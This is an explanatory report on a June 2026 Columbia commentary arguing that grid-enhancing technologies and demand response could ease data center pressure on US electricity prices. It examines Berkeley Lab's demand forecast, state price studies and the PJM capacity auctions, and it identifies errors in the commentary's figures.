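# The June 2026 report on grid-enhancing technologies, demand response and data center electricity prices

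## What the June 2026 report says and who wrote it

Electricity prices in the United States rose faster than inflation in 2025, and data centers, the buildings full of computers behind cloud services and artificial intelligence, have become the fastest-growing source of demand for power. New power plants and long-distance lines take years to build, but two kinds of measure could help sooner. Grid-enhancing technologies (GETs) are hardware and software that let existing transmission lines carry more power. Demand response means that customers cut or shift their electricity use when power is short, for payment or under a contract. In *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth*, a 23 June 2026 commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, Millican, Arent and Sandalow (2026) argued that both could quickly free unused capacity and put off expensive construction. Utility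 Dive, a trade news site for the power industry, reported on the measures as a way to ease the pressure data centers put on electricity prices.

That finding belongs to the Columbia authors, as Utility Dive reported, but people often credit it to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory in California. The confusion probably arises because the same brief mentions Berkeley Lab twice, once for a forecast of data center electricity use released the week before, and once for price data that the Columbia authors had taken from another Berkeley Lab study. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) covered the forecast on 22 June, before the commentary came out. The forecast contains no assessment of GETs or demand response.

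### Authors, evidence and funding

Robin Millican directs research programs at Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy and previously worked at Breakthrough Energy, the clean energy organization that Bill Gates founded. Douglas Arent spent nearly thirty years at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. David Sandalow has held senior posts at the White House, the State Department and the Energy Department. The center calls their piece a commentary in its announcement and a white paper on its website. "Commentary" is more accurate, since the piece is about nine pages long and contains no new modeling.

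Most of the report's price data come from a study that Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle Group published in spring 2026. Its discussion of GETs relies on an earlier Columbia white paper, which Arent co-wrote, and on company announcements and press articles. The report also draws on three roundtables that the center held in New York on 17 December 2025, in Washington on 5 February 2026 and in Austin on 19 March 2026. Regulators, utility executives, academics, policymakers and people from technology companies took part. *Drivers of Electricity Prices and Load Growth in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Arent and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what they said, including the view that large loads have not been a principal driver of price increases so far. The summary attributes such views only to "participants", so a reader cannot tell whether a given opinion came from a regulator or from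 a company that wants to build data centers.

Google.org, the philanthropic arm of Google, which owns data centers, supported the commentary, the roundtable summary and a companion literature review. Millican and colleagues state that the views are their own and not necessarily those of Google.org, but the funding matters because the industry likes the near-term conclusion. In April, Plautz (2026) reported in *New rules could make data centers grid assets* that utilities, technology companies and grid operators were offering demand response as an easier solution while more states threatened moratoriums on new data centers. Other parts of the commentary would suit Google less. Millican and colleagues want large new customers to bear a fair share of the costs they add, and they cite doubts in a Harvard Law School review about whether regulators can keep data center costs off other people's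 bills.

### What a bill pays for

An electricity bill covers generation (making the power), transmission (moving it long distances at high voltage) and distribution (the local poles and wires). The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, puts the average shares at 58, 13 and 29 percent. The average price across all US customers in 2025 was 13.63 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices*. Using those shares as a rough guide, about 8 cents of that went to generation, a little under 2 cents to transmission and about 4 cents to distribution. Households paid 17.30 cents and industrial customers paid 8.62 cents, because power costs less to deliver in bulk at high voltage.

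For the wires, and in many states for the power plants too, regulators decide what a utility may collect. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, the companion literature review, set out the usual formula:

allowed revenue = (rate base × allowed rate of return) + operating expenses

The rate base is the value of the utility's plants, lines and substations after depreciation. Operating expenses include fuel, maintenance and taxes. Regulators then divide the total among households, businesses and industry. A utility that spends $100 million on a new line earns a return on $100 million. If it gets the same capacity out of an old line with $5 million of sensors, it earns a return on $5 million. (The sums are invented, but the incentive is real, and it matters a good deal to the Columbia argument.)

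Generation is priced differently in regions with competitive wholesale markets. Power plants offer electricity at a price, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has met demand. The last offer it accepts sets the price for all of them, so extra demand can raise the price of power that existing customers were already using.

### Congestion and capacity

Congestion occurs when a power line can't safely carry all the electricity that needs to cross it. Suppose a city needs 500 megawatts. A distant wind farm could supply all of it at $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line between them can safely carry only 400 megawatts. A local gas plant has to supply the other 100 at $60 per megawatt-hour, which adds $4,000 to the cost of serving the city for every hour the line stays full. If engineers can show that the line will safely carry a quarter more, the extra cost goes away.

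The consultancy Grid Strategies estimates in *Transmission Congestion in the U.S.* that congestion cost the country more than $12 billion in 2024. That was the fourth year above $10 billion, up from $6 billion to $8 billion a year between 2016 and 2020. Spread over the roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours that Americans buy in a year, $12 billion comes to about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or some 2 percent of the average price. The total is probably an undercount, because congestion is hard to measure in the parts of the West and Southeast that have no organized market. A draft of the U.S. Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) found that most congestion costs fall in 5 percent of hours.

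Capacity is a separate product from energy. A grid needs enough plants to meet demand in its peak hour, including plants that sit idle most of the year. Four US grid operators run markets that pay suppliers for being available, whether or not they generate. The largest price increases have been in PJM, which serves 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets. Its *Understanding Wholesale Capacity Markets* explains that suppliers submit sealed bids, the auction ends when the capacity on offer matches the region's needs, and every winner gets the same clearing price. Demand response can bid too, so a factory that promises to cut 10 megawatts on request is paid for being ready to do so. Utilities pay for the capacity and pass the cost on in bills.

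### Why data centers affect each part

Meta has proposed one AI campus of 1 gigawatt and another of 5 gigawatts, which is more than the 4.5-gigawatt combined capacity of all the power plants in New Hampshire. Rivera Rivota and colleagues explain in the literature review that when loads of that size join a wholesale market, the operator has to call on costlier plants, which can raise the price of both energy and capacity.

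Data centers also cluster, above all in Northern Virginia, Texas and Ohio. One analysis in the review found local wholesale prices up to 20 percent higher near data centers than in places more than 150 miles away. This correlation does not prove that the data centers caused the whole difference, but heavy demand would be expected to raise prices where power lines are congested.

Transmission costs rise because a data center needs high-voltage connections and substations, and often upgrades deeper in the network. Who pays for these is disputed. According to another analysis in the review, ratepayers (the homes and businesses whose bills fund the system) in seven PJM states were liable for $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects that connect data centers. Data centers explain little of the spending on distribution, by contrast. Utilities spent $50.9 billion on it in 2023, 160 percent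 more than in 2003, mainly to replace old equipment, protect the system against storms and connect renewable power.

A new customer can also lower prices by helping to pay for the existing grid. Berkeley Lab's price study found that the states with the fastest demand growth generally saw inflation-adjusted prices fall. A data center's effect on its neighbors' bills depends on whether it brings in more revenue than it adds in costs.

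### Three time horizons

The claim that made the news is only one part of the commentary. Millican and colleagues' central finding is that prices are rising because of how the power system is planned, regulated and paid for, and that demand growth speeds up existing problems. They sort their remedies by how soon each could work.

For the near term they want to get more out of the existing grid. Their reasoning is mostly about time: the average transmission project takes a decade to complete, and construction of new high-voltage lines has fallen to about a fifth of its level in the early 2010s. They name these measures:

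- dynamic line rating, which sets a line's limit from measured or forecast weather and line conditions instead of one fixed, conservative assumption;
- advanced power flow control, meaning devices that change a line's electrical properties so that power shifts from full lines to emptier ones;
- advanced conductors, wires that carry more current than ordinary steel-cored ones and can go up on existing towers (some authors do not count these as GETs, but Millican and colleagues do);
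- demand response, and in particular large-load flexibility, in which very large users such as data centers cut or shift their consumption at peak times;
- rules that make grid planners consider GETs, as FERC's Order 1920 has done since 2024, and that make transmission owners disclose how heavily they use their lines.

The report covers demand response more narrowly than the term suggests. Millican and colleagues' only evidence for it comes from trials at data centers. The report barely mentions programs that pay households or ordinary businesses to use less electricity at peak times, which have a much longer history.

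The medium-term proposals address incentives, cost allocation and delay. Regulators typically allow utilities a return on equity of 9 to 10 percent, which rewards building new infrastructure over using existing infrastructure well. One remedy is performance-based regulation, which ties a utility's profit to results such as lower congestion or faster connections, though Millican and colleagues call the British experience mixed and note that American experience is limited. On cost allocation, they favor contracts that require a data center to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less, along with upfront financial commitments and exit fees. They also want faster permits and a quicker connection queue for new power plants, because a high capacity price does little good if nobody can build in response, and in the meantime the extra money mostly goes to the owners of existing plants.

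The long-term part deals with storms, wildfires and cyberattacks. Some of these costs are much larger than what congestion adds to the average bill. Wildfire prevention and related expenses added about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in California between 2019 and 2024, and storm surcharges in places such as Florida have added 1 to 3 cents. Millican and colleagues recommend spending earlier to strengthen lines and bury them in fire-prone areas. They also suggest that the federal government consider providing reinsurance or capping what a utility owes for fires it did not cause through negligence. Their only point about cybersecurity is that a grid with more connected devices has more weak points and will need sustained investment.

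According to the report, the obstacles to GETs and demand response are institutional, and the main one is the profit rule, which it leaves for the medium term. If utilities earn more from building a new line than from making better use of an old one, it is hard to see why they would hurry to install the cheaper option before that rule changes. Regulators could order them to move faster, but an order to *consider* a technology is a weak one.

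Demand response has a similar problem on the customer's side. Rivera Rivota and colleagues write in their summary of the roundtables that most of the largest cloud companies have so far resisted firm commitments to cut their electricity use on request. Many work to a standard of 99.999 percent availability, which allows about five minutes a year without power. Participants thought that offering data centers faster grid connections in exchange for flexibility might work.

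### No total for savings

Millican and colleagues do not estimate how much these measures would save ratepayers in total, in dollars or in cents per kilowatt-hour, or when customers would notice a difference. They instead cite results from elsewhere: over $50 million in congestion savings at a Pennsylvania utility, an expected £20 million a year from one British project and £390 million over seven years from another, and a 10 to 40 percent cut in computing workload during a simulated peak in Arizona.

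These results cannot be added up because they cover different periods and two countries, and the Arizona result is not an amount of money. Both British figures come from announcements by National Grid, the company that installed the equipment. The largest number, $180 billion by 2050, appears in the commentary as the potential savings from GETs across the United States, but the paper it comes from is about advanced conductors. Utility Dive described it correctly. The evidence in the commentary supports the claim that these tools can work in particular places, but it does not show how much of the price increase from data centers they would offset.

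### Berkeley Lab's forecast of data center demand

The size of that addition depends partly on how much electricity data centers will use. Berkeley Lab's own June 2026 document, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates that they used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of US electricity. Its central estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8 percent, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. If forecasts for the rest of the economy hold, data centers would account for about a third of the growth in US electricity use over those six years.

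To calculate the number, the researchers started with market data on shipments of servers and AI chips, and used assumptions about how long the machines last to estimate how many would be running each year. They multiplied that by the average power each type draws, added storage and networking equipment, and scaled up the result for cooling and electrical losses. In their central estimate for 2030, cooling and electrical losses add 0.36 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses.

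The hardest quantity to pin down is the average power of an AI server, which they calculate like this:

average power = (operating power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

Utilization is a server's average workload over a year as a share of its maximum. Servers that train AI models run at about 80 percent. Servers that answer users' requests may average only 20 percent, because companies install enough of them for the busiest moments. These servers are idle much of the time, so their idle power use matters a lot, but nobody has good data on it from commercial sites. Laboratory measurements suggest it is 20 percent of the rated maximum, while some industry experts told the researchers it could be 50 percent. The researchers used 20 percent for the central estimate and tested an alternative that combined 30 percent with higher utilization. No other single change affected the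 result as much.

| Assumption for 2030 | Terawatt-hours | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 649 | 11.8% |
| 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 | 10.5% |
| 15% more custom-designed AI chips | 664 | 12.1% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 | 10.7% |
| Answering servers idle at higher power and work harder | 782 | 14.2% |
| All uncertainties at their lowest | 521 | 9.5% |
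| All uncertainties at their highest | 843 | 15.3% |

The ends of the range are a stress test in which every assumption errs in the same direction. Smith and colleagues think this is unlikely, and they attach no probabilities. They leave out cryptocurrency mining and do not model technical breakthroughs, new regulation or a shortage of grid power. Omitting a shortage matters here because a data center that cannot get connected uses no electricity. Some other forecasts are close to theirs, and others are far from them. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, gives 9 to 17 percent for 2030, while the International Energy Agency's 2025 projection was only about 430 terawatt-hours.

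The new range is higher than Berkeley Lab's previous forecast mostly because it is for two years later. Utility Dive compared it with the previous forecast of 6.7 to 12 percent, which was for 2028. The new central estimate for 2028 is 464 terawatt-hours, in the middle of the old range.

Annual electricity use is not enough to determine a data center's effect on prices. Two data centers that use the same amount in a year can impose very different costs on the grid if one of them can cut back during the few hours when lines are full and spare plants are scarce. Smith and colleagues did not model hourly demand. They list it as a topic for future research, along with ways of shifting when data centers draw power.

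## Berkeley Lab's evidence on when new demand raises prices

Because a demand forecast alone does not settle what will happen to prices, the Columbia report relied on a separate Berkeley Lab project that compares electricity prices in states where demand grew with prices in states where it shrank. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) covered 48 states up to 2024. The Columbia report used the April 2026 edition of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers*, a data collection the lab compiled with the Brattle Group. According to the Brattle Group's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026), that edition's key findings are largely in line with those of the year before. A July revision kept the headline price figures and extended the data on household bills through 2025.

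The researchers work from public data, mainly what utilities report to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Their basic measure is the all-sector average price, which is the total a state's customers paid for electricity divided by the kilowatt-hours they bought. The 2026 edition covers price trends, the reasons for price changes since 2019 and since 2024, the effects of load growth, and utilities' requests for higher rates. It includes only some of the possible price drivers. It does not study remedies, so it does not estimate what GETs or demand response would save.

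The lab came closest to testing a remedy in a supplementary check in the 2025 article, where Wiser and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the size of a state's demand response programs and its recent price increases. This is weak evidence against demand response, because a comparison of 48 states using a rough measure of program size could easily miss a modest effect.

### Recent prices and what pushed them up

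Electricity prices across all sectors rose 5.3 percent in 2025, or 2.6 percent after inflation. *Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026) reports a 29 percent rise since 2019 before adjusting for inflation, which accounted for most of it. Utility Dive (2026) reported from the July update that real prices were 3 percent above their 2019 level and 6 percent below their 2010 level.

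State price changes varied widely around the national average. Between 2019 and 2025, real prices rose by more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in California, more than 4 cents in Maine, and more than 2 cents in New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts, Maryland, Connecticut and Rhode Island. Rivera Rivota and colleagues note that prices fell in other states, including Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada.

For 2025 alone, the lab identified the main causes of price changes in each state. Fuel and wholesale power costs were a factor in 21 states, distribution costs in 16, spending on power plants in 11, transmission costs in 11 and the recovery of storm costs in 9. Some states are counted more than once, and the counts don't measure how many cents each cause added. Load growth is not one of the five causes, but it can contribute to several of them, for instance when a data center pushes up wholesale prices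 or leads a utility to build a power plant.

GETs and demand response can reduce only some of these costs. Relieving a congested line can lower wholesale costs in the area it serves, but it won't remove a storm surcharge or pay for replacing old poles. Much of the wholesale cost also depends on the price of natural gas, which has little to do with the condition of the grid. *Caught in the Current* (Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, attributes the 10 percent jump in electricity prices in 2022 directly to a surge in gas prices.

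### How growth can lower or raise the average price

How new demand affects prices depends on whether the system has spare capacity, what new supply costs compared with the existing average, and how regulators divide the costs among customers. A hypothetical utility illustrates how these factors interact.

Suppose the utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, mostly for plants and wires, and sells 10 terawatt-hours. The fixed costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Fuel and other variable costs add 4 cents, so the average price is 14 cents. A data center then adds 2 terawatt-hours of demand, and the new average is:

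average price = ($1 billion + new fixed costs) ÷ 12 terawatt-hours + 4 cents

If the existing plants and wires can serve the data center, there are no new fixed costs and the average falls to 12.3 cents. If the utility has to build, new fixed costs under $200 million a year still lower the average, and higher costs raise it. That is the threshold because $200 million spread over the 2 new terawatt-hours is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same as the old system's fixed costs.

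| What happens when the data center arrives | Average for all customers (cents) | Price for existing customers (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| No new fixed costs | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| $100 million a year in new fixed costs | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| $200 million | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| $400 million | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| $100 million, and variable costs rise to 5 cents for everyone | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| $100 million, and the data center pays only 7 cents | 13.2 | 14.4 |

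The fifth case resembles what can happen in a competitive wholesale market. An extra cent per kilowatt-hour on 12 terawatt-hours costs $120 million, which lowers the break-even point for new fixed costs from $200 million to $80 million. In the last case, the data center negotiates a discount. It covers its own variable costs and contributes 3 cents per kilowatt-hour toward fixed costs, which isn't enough to pay for the new equipment. The average price still falls, but existing customers pay more.

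The Columbia argument for GETs and demand response is based on spare capacity. Utilities build for peak demand, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. An analysis that Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite in their literature review found that Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) in California uses only 45 percent of its grid's capacity on average. The analysis also estimates that each gigawatt of new data centers could cut average household bills there by 1 to 2 percent. Hledik (2026), in *The Role of Load Growth in Electricity Price Trends*, describes three ways to use spare capacity: connect new customers where the grid has it, serve them at hours when the grid has it, or pay existing customers to use less at the peak.

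Hledik, one of the Brattle contributors to the price study, also modeled the effect on rates. Load growth with no improvement in system utilization (how much of the grid's capacity customers use on average) raised rates by 1.4 percent. With better utilization, rates fell in every case, by 1.4 to 12 percent. The range is wide partly because the cases make different assumptions about how well the necessary equipment works and what it costs. Hledik's model used distributed energy resources, such as home batteries and smart thermostats, so it supports using the grid more fully in general, not GETs in particular. Hledik did the work for GridLab, a clean energy nonprofit, and the Utilize Coalition, which campaigns for fuller use of the grid.

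### North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska

North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska took on large industrial and data center loads while their inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell. In fast-growing states like these, inflation-adjusted prices generally fell by more than a cent per kilowatt-hour between 2019 and 2025.

North Dakota is the best documented of the three. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues describe demand growth from oil and gas operations and from other commercial and industrial customers. The state had plenty of cheap gas and renewable power, and utilities retired some older, costlier coal units. Its average price in 2025 was under 9 cents, against more than 27 cents in California. A price that low is harder for growth to reduce, because new supply has to be cheaper still or the grid has to have a lot of spare capacity.

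The size of North Dakota's decline is less certain. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues report a fall of 7 percent before adjusting for inflation and 1 percent after, but these figures can't both be right. National prices rose 29 percent in nominal terms and 3 percent in real terms over the same period, which implies inflation of about 25 percent. A 7 percent nominal fall would therefore be a real fall of roughly a quarter.

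The lab points to two causes in all three states. Low-cost energy was available to serve the new customers, and those customers helped pay for the existing grid. Millican and colleagues go further in the Columbia commentary, identifying the low-cost energy as wind and solar and writing that per-unit prices fell for all customers, including households. The lab says only that other customers were not harmed. A household whose price rose only as fast as inflation would fit the lab's description but not the commentary's.

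These are also three successes picked out of fifty states, and success may not last. Real prices fell until 2024 in Virginia and Texas, which have two of the country's largest concentrations of data centers, but prices rose in both states in 2025.

### The comparison across 48 states

The statistical evidence is broader. Wiser and colleagues tried to explain each state's price change between 2019 and 2024 with a regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors contributed when the others are held equal. In simplified form:

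price change = constant + (weights × state factors) + (weight × earlier price change) + error

The factors included growth in electricity sales, rooftop solar, large wind and solar farms, state renewable energy mandates, dependence on gas, major power outages and a separate term for California. A 10 percent increase in sales was associated with a price about 0.6 cents lower, with a standard error of 0.1 cents. Load growth was also associated with lower prices in the four earlier five-year periods, though the result was not statistically significant in two of them.

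The model came within half a cent of the actual price change in 38 of the 48 states. Other factors mattered as much or more. An increase in rooftop solar equal to 5 percent of a state's sales was associated with prices 1.1 cents higher, because utilities had fewer sales over which to spread their fixed costs. The model added 5 cents for California, with its wildfire costs.

Prices could also affect demand, since customers may use less electricity when it gets expensive. Wiser and colleagues argue that customers change their use too little within five years for this to matter much. Siting decisions seem harder to dismiss. Companies building data centers or factories look for power that is cheap and likely to stay cheap, so some states may have attracted demand because of their price outlook. Part of the pattern also comes from states where sales shrank, and rising prices there are weak evidence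 of what happens when demand grows very fast.

A comparison between states also misses any effect that all states share. If data center construction makes transformers more expensive everywhere, utilities in states without data centers pay more too. That common increase becomes part of the regression's constant, not its estimate of the effect of load growth. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues think that proposed data centers are already contributing to a shortage of grid equipment. Within a regional market, demand in one state can also raise the capacity price in neighboring states. If a neighbor's prices rise this way while its own demand stays flat, the comparison would understate any price increase caused by load growth.

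### Why the next few years could differ

Demand growth was associated with lower prices during a period when total demand grew slowly. Americans bought 4,051 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, only 6 percent more than in 2019. Much of the rise in utilities' costs came from replacing and strengthening old equipment, which they would have had to do anyway, so extra sales mainly spread those costs over more electricity.

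The growth that utilities now expect will require more construction. In 2021 they forecast 24 gigawatts of additional peak demand over five years, and by 2024 the five-year forecast had reached 166 gigawatts. New equipment costs far more than the equipment already on the system. Since 2019, producer prices have risen 89 percent for transformers, 77 percent for switchgear and 152 percent for wire and cable. Tax credits for wind and solar are also expiring. New fixed costs are therefore approaching the equivalent of the $200 million threshold in the invented utility example, and in some places exceeding it.

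Rivera Rivota and colleagues make this argument in the literature review, but they add that some of the expensive new plants would replace old ones anyway, and that a data center that helps pay for them can still save its neighbors money. They also cite estimates that measures such as efficiency, virtual power plants (many small devices managed together), GETs and advanced conductors could meet around 260 gigawatts of new demand, possibly faster and at lower cost than new power plants.

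In their article, Wiser and colleagues expected load growth in 2025 to have a positive effect in some places and a negative one in others. They cited the mid-Atlantic capacity auctions as proof that a sudden increase in demand can raise retail prices quickly. How long the price increase lasts depends on whether anyone can build affordable new supply.

### Why households benefited less

When Wiser and colleagues repeated their analysis for residential prices alone, the benefit of load growth was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They note that commercial customers led the growth in demand and that the way utilities allocate costs has tended to favor large customers. Since 2019, residential prices have risen 33 percent, commercial prices 26 percent and industrial prices 27 percent, without adjusting for inflation.

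Some of the difference may come from a change in the mix of sales. Industrial customers pay 8.62 cents per kilowatt-hour, against an average of 13.63 cents across all customers. If total sales grew by 10 percent and all the new sales were at the industrial price, the average would fall by almost half a cent even if no existing customer paid less. The actual effect must have been smaller, because most of the growth was commercial and commercial customers generally pay more than industrial ones. Still, a falling all-sector average doesn't prove that households gained.

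The widening gap also does not prove that households are subsidizing data centers. Distribution costs have been rising quickly, and a large customer connected at high voltage makes little use of neighborhood poles and wires, so a fair allocation would assign most of that increase to households. Wiser and colleagues left the reasons for the gap to later research.

The literature review cites mixed evidence on whether other customers subsidize data centers. One study it cites found that very large data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi either had no effect on other customers' rates or paid more than it cost to serve them. For a typical 100-megawatt site, the surplus was about $3.4 million in 2025, or roughly 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour if the site ran at full power all year.

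The review also presents the opposing argument, that utilities shift data center costs onto other customers. They can classify a major new power line as a reliability project and charge everyone for it, or build plants meant to last 40 to 50 years for demand that never arrives. They can also offer data centers discounts in confidential contracts. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because the confidentiality keeps them from comparing what a data center pays with what it costs to serve. New contracts that assign more of the cost to data centers may help, if regulators check the results.

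### Rhodium and Charles River on the same question

Two other studies reach similar conclusions about the recent past. Paul Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues at Rhodium find that load growth has been associated with lower prices nationally and has not been a major driver of increases outside PJM. For 2026 to 2030, they expect load growth to be high enough to raise costs unless policy or market rules change. They see no major force about to bring prices down. They also see no "quick fix", unlike the Columbia researchers. The Rhodium study is not fully independent of Berkeley Lab's work, because Donohoo-Vallett is also an author of the lab's March 2026 slides.

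The consultancy Charles River Associates wrote *US retail electricity rate trends analysis* (DeCourcey and Saraswat, 2026) for the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities. DeCourcey and Saraswat concentrate on residential rates and conclude that data centers have generally not raised them. Their exception is again PJM, where they attribute part of the rise in capacity prices to data center demand. The institute's members have an interest in this result because they sell power to data centers and earn returns on what they build to serve them. Even so, the conclusion is more modest than the commentary's claim that data centers lowered rates.

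### Errors in the commentary's price figures

Several figures in the Columbia commentary do not match their sources, and the most important error is in the cost of capacity. Millican and colleagues write that capacity payments added nearly 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to average wholesale costs nationally in 2025, with another 0.6 cents expected in 2026. Berkeley Lab reports those increases, 0.9 and 0.6 cents, only for PJM. Millican and colleagues also give the PJM increase as 1.5 cents over the two years, which is the sum of the two figures they call national.

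The national version is also implausible. The average US price rose 5.3 percent in 2025 to 13.63 cents, an increase of about 0.7 cents. Under that version, capacity payments alone would have added more than that.

The commentary's household figures have a similar problem. Millican and colleagues say that residential prices rose 6 percent in 2025, or 2.6 percent after inflation. But the lab's 2.6 percent figure is for all customers, whose prices rose 5.3 percent before inflation. At the same rate of inflation, a 6 percent rise would be about 3.3 percent after inflation. Their footnote cites federal price and inflation statistics instead of the lab's study, so they appear to have combined two sets of data.

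They also write that residential bills rose 27 percent between 2019 and 2024, but the data they cite are for prices, and a bill also depends on how much electricity a household uses. They attribute to the lab a finding that about a third of American households spend more than 5 percent of their income on electricity. In Utility Dive's account of the July update, it is about a third of households earning less than $50,000 a year.

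This doesn't overturn the commentary's central point that demand growth can push prices either way, but the capacity error does change where relief might come from. Demand response can save customers money by reducing the capacity a region has to buy. The 1.5-cent increase that makes those savings attractive is specific to PJM, and customers in most other states are not paying it.

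## The PJM capacity market, where data centers raise prices and demand response can lower them

PJM's capacity costs have risen because the price in its main auction rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year beginning June 2024 to $325 for the year beginning June 2028. A megawatt-day is one megawatt of capacity kept available for one day. At the newer price, a plant credited with 100 megawatts earns $32,500 a day, or almost $12 million a year, in addition to its revenue from electricity sales.

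### How the auction works

PJM holds a "base residual auction" for each delivery year, which runs from June to the following May. It normally holds the auction three years ahead, but it has fallen behind and only announced the 2028/29 results in July 2026. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) has enough detail to follow that auction from start to finish.

PJM starts with a forecast of peak demand, which is about 166,000 megawatts for 2028/29. It then adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, sized to meet its standard of running short on no more than one day in ten years. PJM calculates that this requires total capacity 20 percent above the peak, or about 199,000 megawatts.

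Some of that equipment will fail when the grid is under the most strain, so PJM counts each plant at less than its full size, based on how much power it is likely to deliver in the riskiest hours. This reduced figure is called accredited capacity. On average, a megawatt of equipment counts as about 0.78 megawatts, so the 199,000 megawatts become a requirement of 156,013 megawatts. The requirement is lower than the forecast peak only because it is measured in accredited capacity.

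PJM uses a sloped demand curve, so the amount of capacity it buys can differ from the target. The price is high when capacity is scarce and falls as supply grows past the target. Without the slope, the price would jump to the ceiling if supply were one megawatt short of the target and drop toward zero if it were one megawatt over. PJM ties the curve to the cost of building a new gas turbine, and a proposal it made with Pennsylvania's utility regulator put the highest price at about $550 per megawatt-day.

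Suppliers then submit their offers. Owners of existing plants generally have to take part, and PJM limited their offer prices because the region failed its test for market power. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and the clearing price is where supply meets the demand curve. An area that can't import enough power may clear at a higher price. Some utilities stay out of the auction and arrange their own capacity, which came to 10,864 megawatts for 2028/29.

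Since the auction for 2026/27, PJM has also kept the price between a floor of about $175 and a cap of about $325. Utility Dive reports that the cap came from an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. PJM has since extended the limits to cover four auctions, and July's was the third (PJM 2026). PJM rejects any offer above the cap, even if the demand curve would support it.

### Why a small shortage moves the price so much

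A power plant takes years to build, so a higher price brings in hardly any more capacity for a delivery year only two years away. In July, PJM accepted all but 77 megawatts of the year-round capacity offered and still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement.

PJM then simulated the same auction without the cap and floor. It would have bought just the remaining 77 megawatts, but the price would have reached $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in the Commonwealth Edison area of northern Illinois. The total would have been $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. In other words, an extra $13.3 billion would have bought less than a tenth of a percent more capacity. (PJM warns that it doesn't know how suppliers would have bid without a cap, and that a cap can reduce investment in later years.)

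High prices have not brought much investment so far. New plants and upgrades contributed 774 megawatts in the auction for 2027/28 and 525 megawatts in the auction for 2028/29. The two auctions were only seven months apart, as Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* points out, which left developers little time to react. PJM blames the shortfall in the earlier auction on surging data center demand and supply chain problems. It has also admitted that committing to a price for only one year does not secure enough supply, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey.

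The table shows how prices have changed. The data center column shows the peak demand from existing and planned data centers that PJM included in its forecast for each auction.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Simulated price without the cap | Auction total | Data center demand (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | $2.2 billion | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | $14.7 billion | 7,927 |
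| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | 11,993 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | 17,071 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | 21,470 |

Growing data center demand was one cause of the jump in 2025/26. PJM also switched to a new accreditation method that year, which reduced the capacity that suppliers could offer. In a complaint to FERC, consumer advocates from Illinois, Maryland and New Jersey blamed existing capacity that owners had left out or withheld, barriers to new suppliers, and weak control of market power. According to Utility Dive, a rerun of the auction could have led to more than $5 billion in refunds.

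### What the market monitor attributes to data centers

PJM's independent market monitor estimates how much data centers add to the cost of a capacity auction by calculating what it would have cost without their demand in the forecast. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes to data centers $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the July auction's $16.4 billion cost, and $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the total cost of the last four auctions.

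The effect is large because data centers make up about 13 percent of the forecast peak for 2028/29. Without them, the requirement would have been about 20,000 megawatts lower, and PJM would have had a surplus of about 13,000 megawatts instead of a shortage.

Existing data centers are customers like any others, so it is fair to ask how much of the cost comes from new ones. All data centers together accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion that customers paid for 2025/26, according to the monitor's figures quoted in the trade publication RTO Insider. Forecast data center growth alone raised the total by 115 percent, so a little over half of what customers paid was due to data centers that PJM expected but that were not yet running.

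The data center share fell from 63 percent in that auction to 38 percent in July, although data center demand almost tripled. The most likely reason is the price cap, which limits how far the actual price can rise above what it would have been without data centers. If the July auction had cost $29.7 billion, as in PJM's simulation, and the bill without data centers had stayed at $10.1 billion, the difference would have been almost $20 billion.

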